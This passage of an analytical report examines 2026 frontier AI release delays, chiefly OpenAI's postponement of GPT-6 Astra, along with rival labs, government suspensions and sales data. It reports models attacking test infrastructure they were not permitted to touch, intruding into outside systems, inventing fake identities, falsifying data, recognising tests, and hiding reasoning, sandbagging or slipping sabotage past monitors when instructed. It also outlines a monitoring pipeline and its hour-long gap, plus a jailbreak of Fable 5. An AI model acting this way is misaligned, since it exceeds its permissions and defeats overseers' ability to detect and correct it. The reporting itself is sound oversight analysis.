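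For the second row, OpenAI used the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The Hugging Face break-in centred on similar problems. OpenAI planted a second flag in the surrounding test infrastructure, which was easier to break into but which the model had no permission to attack. Sol at maximum reasoning effort attacked the infrastructure in 55.4 percent of tests (56 percent in OpenAI's report of 1 September). Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 percent of cases. The test covers only two planted services. In a revision six days after the release, OpenAI stressed that a model with no failures in such tests may still be unreliable elsewhere.

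The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found failures in a different setting: simulated hacking exercises that were hard, where earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked outsiders in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent, when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they excluded internet access more explicitly. In some runs it invented fake identities to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. Other AI models simulated everything Astra interacted with, and Astra often suspected this, so it might have behaved better with real targets. But models from other companies have wrongly concluded that real systems were simulated. The improvement from 55.4 percent to none is therefore good evidence about one kind of temptation, but weaker evidence that Astra stays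 within its task in general.

Despite the delay, Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had only three days with a nearly final version of Astra. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. However, in about half of Apollo's samples at maximum effort, Astra's reasoning referred to being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

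After the delay, Astra behaved better than Sol but was harder to supervise, a decline that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists among the most important facts about the launch. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the notes it writes while working on a problem. OpenAI tested whether its models could follow instructions about those notes, such as avoiding certain words, because a model that controls its notes could also hide its intentions. For notes of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. A specialised monitor that also checked Astra's actions caught almost all of the sabotage in tests.

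### How much of the improvement came from the delay

None of these tests compares the September version of Astra with the version that existed on 7 August. OpenAI used an older model as the baseline, so the results can't separate the effect of the extra weeks from the other differences between the two models. Nor can anyone count the misuse or accidents that a release on schedule would have led to, since it never happened. The best available evidence is what OpenAI has said about when it did the work.

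The new controls on training and testing clearly belong to this period. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and frontier reinforcement learning runs, and left out some other work in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. From 7 August it added every other use of Astra with tools. The system works in stages:

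1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text.
2. They pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning.
3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something concerning.
4. If the alert is serious and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work.

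A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. Anthropic's equivalent for testing environments blocks a suspicious action before it happens. In the same weeks, OpenAI separated risky work from the internet, encrypted its saved copies of Astra and reduced what a compromised job could reach. After retrospective tests, OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, much of the remedy was to apply existing protections where it had not used them, and a lab can do a lot of that in a few weeks.

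Much of Astra's better behaviour came from work that began before the delay. OpenAI credits "several long-running alignment workstreams", including changes to pretraining. Those changes must predate the delay, because OpenAI had already moved on to reinforcement learning on Astra when the pause began. OpenAI had also strengthened its protections against cyber misuse with every launch since February.

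It is harder to tell whether the refusal rate rose because of the delay, since OpenAI attributes the increase to new training techniques but does not say when it introduced them. OpenAI strengthened alignment training during the two-week pause, so some of the improvement may date from then. The cause of the result on planted targets is also unclear. OpenAI designed that test after the break-in and did not train Astra on matching traps, but Astra's training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

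Based on this record, the delay's main result was probably better control of OpenAI's own models, which remains useful after rivals catch up. Much of the change in the headline percentages probably came from earlier work.

### What OpenAI said it cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate does not include the cost of the delay itself.

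OpenAI said monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model, as opposed to updating it). With a fixed supply of computing power, a job that needs ten weeks of inference would take twelve with monitoring. Each new model requires this extra compute, so monitoring could slow OpenAI for longer than the weeks it lost in August. OpenAI also monitors customers' use of Astra with tools, and warned that its checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work.

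The delay may also have helped OpenAI keep researchers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more would have left without a pause. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems and several other senior staff working on safety and ethics.

### What rivals released, and where Astra ranked

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, three days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale. Stronger competition arrived the week Astra debuted, when Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Anthropic's were Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it describes as its strongest released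 models for cybersecurity. Meta had just released Muse Spark 1.3. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* lists Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash among the models OpenAI compared with Astra.

Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, five points below Claude Fable 5.1 and also behind Muse Spark 1.3 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*). GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 61, so releasing Astra a few weeks earlier would probably not have improved OpenAI's position on that index.

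Astra looked stronger in particular skills. It solved 42.4 percent of ExploitGym, compared with 30.3 percent for Sol, and OpenAI's own comparisons put it ahead of Anthropic's models on most benchmarks. On Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, it matched Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task. Some results depended heavily on the test setup. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 62.7 percent with the standard one. If customers wanted Astra for those particular skills, OpenAI could have lost sales through the delay that the general index does not reflect.

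### Anthropic's case for not pausing

On 14 August, a week after OpenAI's warning, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company was not slowing development broadly. Its staff were heavily using Model 2, an unreleased system somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

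In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that its models are probably bad at acting covertly, so testing and monitoring would probably have revealed any severe and widespread misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from what remains. Mowshowitz accepts the "low" rating for now but doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem. Until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, Anthropic had not noticed that its models had access to the open internet during tests, or that they had intruded into real systems three times. The office of US Rep. Casar makes the same criticism in a letter, noting that the earliest intrusion went undetected for about three months.

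The report described another lapse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover the contractors' conversations for eleven months. The argument that safeguards make a pause unnecessary therefore depends on evidence that the safeguards are switched on.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, disclosed that the company had paused some training after its own incidents, stopping its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal tests. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August. Since Anthropic reported the first incidents on 30 July, the training pause probably overlapped with the publication of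 its argument that it did not need one. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covers both the earlier argument and the later disclosure.

In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. Before the summer, it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The two labs therefore differed less than their mid-August announcements suggested, although only OpenAI announced that it was delaying a release. Because both lost some training time that summer, OpenAI may have lost less ground to its closest rival than if it had paused alone.

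### How others judged the delay

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. In Toner's view, pacing means taking as long as it takes to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than waiting for a fixed period. The newsletter mtslive, in *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, welcomed the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped training on its own over safety, having previously only held back releases.

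Others thought the delay came late. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who wanted labs to slow down next time before they lost control of anything. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, described closely tracking what agents do as a basic part of monitoring them. This suggests that OpenAI used some of the delay to put in place precautions it should already have taken.

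Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, considered the pauses a good first step but objected that each lab was deciding for itself when to slow down. He wanted pacing that others could predict and verify, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that a temporary pause by one company was not enough and that governments should stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems.

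An analyst known as ChrisGPT had the opposite worry, that if Anthropic carried on while the others slowed, it would probably be first to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had been slowing part of its training too, which weakens that prediction. But OpenAI could not have counted on this when it announced its delay. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters at the time that labs and countries needed to start building tools to coordinate such slowdowns.

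## Restricted releases, government-ordered delays and earlier cases

Four months before OpenAI delayed Astra, Anthropic gave a few dozen organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. In June the US government began to hold back models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. These cases and two older ones differ in who had to wait, for how long and why.

### Claude Mythos Preview

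Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access to roughly 50 organisations, many of them through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software before attackers do. In the announcement, which Willison quotes, the company said it did not plan to make this model generally available. It wanted everyone to have models of the same class eventually, but it first had to build safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test them on a less risky Opus model.

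Anthropic initially chose to restrict access itself, but by the end of April the White House had urged it not to broaden access, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On 2 June, after consulting the government and others for several weeks, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), warned that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release such capabilities generally.

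A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public without giving access to everything the model could do. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the new version for vetted users, except that it passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic had found a way to block almost everything close to the dangerous skill, which is easier than telling attackers from defenders, and accepted that this would also block some legitimate work.

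Most of a Mythos-class model's abilities therefore reached the public nine weeks after the announcement, or 15 weeks after Anthropic began using the first version internally. The full hacking ability remained limited to vetted users, and Anthropic gave no clear timeline for offering it more widely. A lab that can withhold only the skill it considers dangerous gives up much less than one that withholds the whole model, because it can still sell the model for coding and office work.

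### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

To measure the lead in hacking, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a special version of the ECI. Most test exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI estimated in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

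Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend line, which would have reached its level in early November. OpenAI was also ahead of the line, by three months. If it had kept that lead, it would have reached Mythos Preview's level in early August, about 17 weeks after the Mythos announcement. The intervals are so wide that OpenAI's lag could have been anything from zero to about a year.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Companies disclosed many more serious flaws after Glasswing began, but the programme included up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used, heavily audited data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. Epoch AI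 thinks the improvement was probably in raising fewer false alarms overall and better judging which flaws were serious.

An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. If older models were already good at finding flaws, withholding Mythos Preview mainly denied attackers help with exploiting them. That is still valuable, because many flaws are public before everyone has installed the fix.

### When a rival caught up

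The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both companies' models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this does not show that the model could break into a well-defended company. On 30 April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking tasks.

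OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Axios notes that Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to 18 months to catch up, but its lead appeared to have lasted about two weeks.

But AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, and Glasswing partners had a stronger one from the start. In May, AISI tested a newer version for *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* That version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI adds that several of the benchmarks people first used to compare the two models hid the difference because both models scored close to the maximum.

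Ten attempts per model are too few to show with much confidence which model was better at The Last Ones. If the two were equally good, Mythos Preview would still lead by at least as large a margin about 18 percent of the time. Epoch AI's combined score is stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead, because it draws on many tests.

OpenAI's next model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, came closer. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes it as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. This was OpenAI's own comparison, on one benchmark, so the date when a rival matched Mythos Preview depends on what counts as a match.

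| Possible match | Date (2026) | Weeks after the Mythos announcement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 equals the early version | 23 April | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol equals the partners' version, limited preview | 26 June | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol equals the partners' version, general release | 9 July | 13 |

The independent evidence supports a lag of at least nine weeks, because Epoch AI still judged GPT-5.5 to be clearly behind in its review of 11 June. OpenAI's comparison suggests 11 to 13 weeks. Both estimates exceed the seven weeks that a model typically spends in first place. The median time that other labs took to match the leading models in general capability was 11 weeks. Counting from Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos would add six weeks to the lag.

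OpenAI caught up much sooner in general capability. GPT-5.5 Pro, released on the same day as GPT-5.5, scored slightly higher on the ECI than Fable 5 later did. If Mythos Preview was no better than Fable 5, OpenAI had an equal or better model on sale for almost seven weeks while Anthropic had none. The nine-week delay was therefore much longer than the lag in general capability, which mattered to most customers, but probably no longer than the lag that mattered to attackers.

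OpenAI also put strict guardrails on the public version of GPT-5.5 and let only vetted defenders use versions with fewer. Attackers who wanted a Mythos-class hacking model without effective safeguards would probably have had to wait for an open-weight one. When DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI could usually get it to comply by asking again. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to 10 months. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November, although AISI warned that open-weight developers might not reproduce so large a jump on the usual schedule.

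### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the afternoon of 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department had used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad.

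The government's letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. For one flaw, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

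If Anthropic was right, R was already zero for everything in the Amazon report, so the suspension did not delay anyone's exposure to it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and officials may have feared that the same technique would unlock more than the researchers had shown. But Anthropic also wrote that government testers had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to argue that the old ones had left the public in serious danger.

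Anthropic spent part of the suspension training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what users ask and what the model answers. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. For the first two weeks, the order kept Mythos 5 from people defending critical software as well as from possible attackers. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

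Fable 5 stayed first on the Artificial Analysis index throughout the suspension, although customers could not use it. A model can therefore lead the index for longer than its maker can profit from the lead.

### The staged rollout of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before it announced the model on 26 June. It knew it might have to stagger the release but, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it did not expect officials to require approval for each customer or limit the launch to around 20 companies. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, requested the restrictions because they wanted to test the security of new models before a wider release, Quartz (2026) reported. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days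 after the preview began.

The government's power over OpenAI was less formal than its power over Anthropic. In early June, the president had ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for labs to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, whereas Nolan wrote that the government had forced the company to delay. OpenAI had good reason to agree, since it had just seen Anthropic lose a model already on sale. It still said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from defenders.

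It is unclear how much safer the 13 days made the model. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports Altman's statement that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, but does not list them. OpenAI wrote in its system card for the general release that Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those of earlier models. Much of the work on these safeguards came before the preview. By 26 June, OpenAI had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request.

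The government was mainly concerned about what customers might do with GPT-5.6. On 21 July, 12 days after the general release, OpenAI disclosed that Sol was one of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in was an internal accident, so no staged release could have prevented it. OpenAI had already warned in the system card that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions users had not asked for, though it rarely did so.

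Fable 5 came back on sale while OpenAI waited, so Anthropic's newest model was on the market eight days before OpenAI's. Meta and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, also released updated models in the week of GPT-5.6's general release. Early testers disagreed about which of the two leading models was better, with some finding Fable 5 more intelligent and others finding GPT-5.6 more reliable for everyday tasks.

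The two interventions also changed what the labs asked of the government. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that, by mid-July, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a proposal for outside testing of frontier models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block a release, which would replace improvised orders with a set procedure.

### Why imposed delays are better evidence of cost

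A lab that delays a release has usually decided that it can afford to, so past delays can understate what a typical delay would cost. Suppose a month's delay would cost $50 million for half of all launches and $450 million for the other half, and labs delay only when the cost is $50 million. A study of past delays would put the cost of a month at $50 million, but the average across all launches would be $250 million.

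The suspension of Fable 5 avoids much of this problem because Anthropic did not choose it. The order took effect immediately, so neither the company nor its customers could prepare. The dates are also clearer than those of the Astra delay, since Fable 5 went off sale on 12 June and returned on 1 July. In principle, researchers can compare what customers did before, during and after the suspension.

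It was still far from a controlled experiment. The government acted against a model that it considered unusually good at hacking, and such a model is probably also unusually valuable for ordinary programming, so a lab might lose less by delaying an average model. Withdrawing a product is also more disruptive than postponing it, since customers may already have built it into their work. Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat, had been testing GPT-5.6 before its general release. When Browne's team lost access, Browne wrote, "I quickly started to go insane without it."

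Other features of the case could make a delay look less harmful to the lab than it normally is. Anthropic's main rival was also holding back its newest model for the last few days of the suspension. Customers could blame the government for the interruption, but they would blame the lab for a delay it chose. Some may have postponed their spending until July. A temporary loss in June would then look permanent, or be hidden if the July figures also include new customers.

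The before-and-after comparison is weak too. Three days of sales are not enough to establish normal demand for Fable 5. The version that returned in July had a stricter filter, and until 7 July Anthropic let many subscribers use it for up to half of their weekly allowance at no extra charge. Any change in demand could be due to the filter, the offer or the suspension. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so it may have slowed the company's research, which an ordinary release delay would not do.

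The suspension of Fable 5 is better evidence than GPT-5.6 of what a lab loses, though it shows the losses from an abrupt withdrawal. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI knew about the government's concerns in advance, negotiated the terms and could keep serving a few important customers, so that case is closer to a chosen delay.

### Anthropic's first Claude, 2022

Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and did not release it publicly for most of a year. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it chose to use the model for safety research first, and began offering it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It was worried mainly about speeding up the race between labs, and less about misuse of that model.

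OpenAI started the race anyway when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic waited another 15 weeks and released Claude on 14 March 2023, the day GPT-4 came out. By then, most people associated AI with ChatGPT. Nobody can know whether an earlier Claude would have had the same success, or set off the boom a few months sooner.

Anthropic may also have had less of a lead than the public record suggested. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and then spent months testing it, so for much of the time that Anthropic was holding back Claude, OpenAI had an unreleased model that was probably stronger. The delay could still have achieved its purpose for a while, since a race for customers begins only when somebody releases a product.

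### OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025

On 11 July 2025, Altman postponed an open-weight model that OpenAI had planned to release the following week. The company wanted to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and Altman noted that it could not take the weights back once they were public. OpenAI had already postponed the model in June, but Altman attributed that delay to an unexpected research advance, so only the second delay was clearly about safety.

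A closed model's developer can repair its safeguards after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in under three weeks. With an open-weight model, AISI explains, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and others can remove its safeguards. Testing before release is therefore much more valuable for open-weight models. Suppose extra tests have a 5 percent chance of revealing a dangerous ability that would otherwise be discovered three weeks after launch. If the model is closed and the developer can fix it as soon as the ability is discovered, the tests prevent an average of 0.15 weeks of exposure. If the model is open-weight and remains useful to attackers for a year, they prevent an average of 2.6 weeks, about 17 times as much.

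OpenAI used the delay partly to test the worst case by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker with the weights might. The model still stayed below the company's High threshold and added little to what existing open-weight models could do. OpenAI released two versions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned.

The Chinese developer Moonshot released the open-weight Kimi K2 on the day Altman announced the delay, and two other Chinese developers, Alibaba and Zhipu, followed with strong models later in July. OpenAI therefore lost some of its chance to stand out among open-weight developers. But the delay was short and OpenAI's main business was closed models, so this was probably one of the less damaging delays.

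### The cases side by side

| Case | Who had to wait | How long | Reason | Rivals meanwhile | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022–23 | The public | Most of a year | Fear of speeding up the race | ChatGPT | Release on the same day as GPT-4 |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | Everyone outside OpenAI and its testers | About 3 weeks | More tests before an irreversible release | Kimi K2 and other Chinese open-weight models | Release after worst-case tests |
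| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Everyone except about 50, later about 200, organisations | 9 weeks until Fable 5; longer for full hacking ability | Risk of cyberattacks | GPT-5.5 | Fable 5, with risky requests going to a weaker model |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | All customers | 19 days; 14 for some Mythos 5 users | Government order after a report of a jailbreak | Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | Return with a stricter filter |
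| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Everyone except about 20 companies | 13 days | Government request for security testing | Return of Fable 5; updates from Meta and SpaceXAI | General release after unspecified changes |

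## What a delay costs the lab

A lab that holds back a model loses sales until it releases the model. Other losses can outlast the delay. A customer who moves to a rival may stay there, a researcher who resigns rarely comes back, and a lab that stops training may be late with its next model. These lasting losses largely determine how much a delay hurts the lab, and they are the hardest to measure.

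### Sales before, during and after the delays

The most detailed public data on business customers come from Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills for about 70,000 American companies. Each month it calculates the share of them that pay OpenAI or Anthropic any amount. The table combines figures from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* and Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). The rounded figures for May come from Сизов's *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (2026). The June and September figures are calculated from the change Ramp reports for the following month.

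| Month (2026) | Event | Pay OpenAI | Pay Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 released | 39% | 41% |
| June | Fable 5 released, then suspended | 39.5% | 42.4% |
| July | Fable 5 returns; general release of GPT-5.6 | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| August | OpenAI delays Astra | 39.8% | 43.8% |
| September | Astra released | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| October | – | 40.6% | 44.8% |

Anthropic gained about 1.4 points in June, although its best model was not on sale for most of the month. OpenAI gained 0.1 points while it was delaying Astra and 0.8 points in the month it released the model, as we would expect if some customers had waited. But August was slow for Anthropic too, and Ramp says many engineers take holidays then. Ramp also revises its data, so the September jump may be partly a correction.

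Spending can change a lot without changing the number of customers. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, finds that 1 percent of businesses bring in 80 percent of the two labs' revenue. If those firms moved half their work to a rival but kept their accounts, the table would not change.

Revenue estimates fill part of this gap. They are usually annualised, which means scaling up a recent month or quarter to a full year. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue grew by 50 percent between the second and third quarters, so the quarter that included the Astra delay was strong. The Financial Times, which Willison quotes, attributed the growth to the July launch of GPT-5.6.

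The data vendor TickerTrends tracked OpenAI's revenue in the weeks around Astra's release. *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI’s ARR Growth* (2026) estimates that annualised revenue rose from $44.5 billion on 27 August to $50.4 billion on 24 September. If Astra caused the whole $5.9 billion increase, and releasing it four weeks earlier would have brought that increase forward by four weeks, the delay cost OpenAI $5.9 billion × 4/52, or about $0.45 billion in revenue. The true cost was probably lower, since OpenAI was already growing before Astra came out.

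Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below the company's expectations. The shortfall is about $1 billion a month, more than twice the estimated cost of the whole Astra delay. The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. The model came out only in mid-November, so it can't explain the lack of growth in October, but their account suggests that releasing a disappointing model on time can hurt sales more than releasing a good one late.

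Anthropic's accounts also show little sign of damage from holding models back. It withheld Mythos for most of the second quarter, then lost Fable 5 for the last 18 days of June. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, puts revenue for that quarter at $11.6 billion, up 144 percent from the first. In the third quarter, with Fable 5 on sale, growth slowed to 47 percent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to several unpopular Opus models, the rule that Anthropic must retain Fable users' data, and competition from Astra.

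Anthropic may have lost few sales in the spring because it could not have served many more customers. *OpenAI focuses on business users amid competition with rival Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) describes limits that made some heavy users wait hours to use Claude in April. When a lab is this short of computing power, withholding a new model leaves more capacity for the models it already sells.

None of these figures isolates the effect of a delay, because a rival's launch, a price cut or a government order also affected sales in nearly every month of 2026. The figures do suggest that any loss from a delay of a few weeks was too small to stand out from the other changes in sales.

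### Whether customers who leave come back

Most of the labs' business customers can switch quickly. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes the cost of switching between models as minimal. Many firms also already have accounts with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) found that in January 79 percent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. Sixteen percent of all businesses paid both labs, or about 41 percent of those that paid either. By May, Ramp (2026) put that share at 52 percent.

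A firm with two suppliers can send more work to one when the other is late, without cancelling anything. Anthropic earned 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from usage and 21 percent from subscriptions, so it loses money as soon as customers move their work. The work can come back just as fast. Sacra describes companies shifting tasks between OpenAI and Anthropic whenever a new release changes which model does them best.

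About 4 percent of businesses cancel each month at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In February, Ramp took the similar rates as evidence that firms were adding Anthropic without dropping OpenAI. In May, it reported that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. Both can be true only if many of the customers who switched kept their old accounts, or if switching became much more common during the spring. OpenAI's share of businesses did fall in April, so an increase in switching may be part of the explanation.

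When customers can easily switch models, they are more likely to leave during a delay, but the lab can win them back with a good model. The greater danger is that customers stay with the first model that does a particular job well enough and stop looking.

Some usage data support this. OpenRouter is a service that lets developers use many labs' models. According to Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology, about 84 percent of the tokens (the chunks of text that labs charge for) used on its leading named models went to models behind the state of the art. Six models accounted for 80 percent of the volume in one week of August, at an average of 2.5 percent of Fable 5's price. Developers who have found a cheap model that works seem slow to replace it. Most would not have bought a new frontier model anyway, so a lab loses little of their business by waiting. It has more to lose on tasks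 that no earlier model could do, because customers may stay with the rival whose model does them first.

However, OpenRouter's users are unusually sensitive to price. Among Ramp's customers, Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra accounted for 69.5 percent of spending in October. Neither company's data follow individual tasks from one model to the next, so we can't tell how often customers stay with the first model to do a job. Sacra's profile names only one departing customer, Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts. Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same market, and a late release had nothing to do with the move.

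### A worked estimate

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, or about $5.16 billion every four weeks. How much of this would a four-week delay put at risk?

In Ramp's July data, Fable 5 accounted for 11.4 percent of business spending on Anthropic's models about a month after its launch, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 23 percent of spending on OpenAI's. Ramp attributes Fable 5's weak uptake to its price, which is about twice Sol's. With these shares as the low and high assumptions, a delay puts $0.59 billion to $1.19 billion of sales at stake.

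The lab may not lose all of that revenue. Some customers would use its older models, so it would keep their money. Others would put off the work, and the lab would be paid later. The rest would go to a rival or do without, and the lab would lose their spending. No one has measured these proportions. In the low case below, half the spending moves to the lab's older models, a quarter comes later and a quarter is lost. In the high case, all of it is lost.

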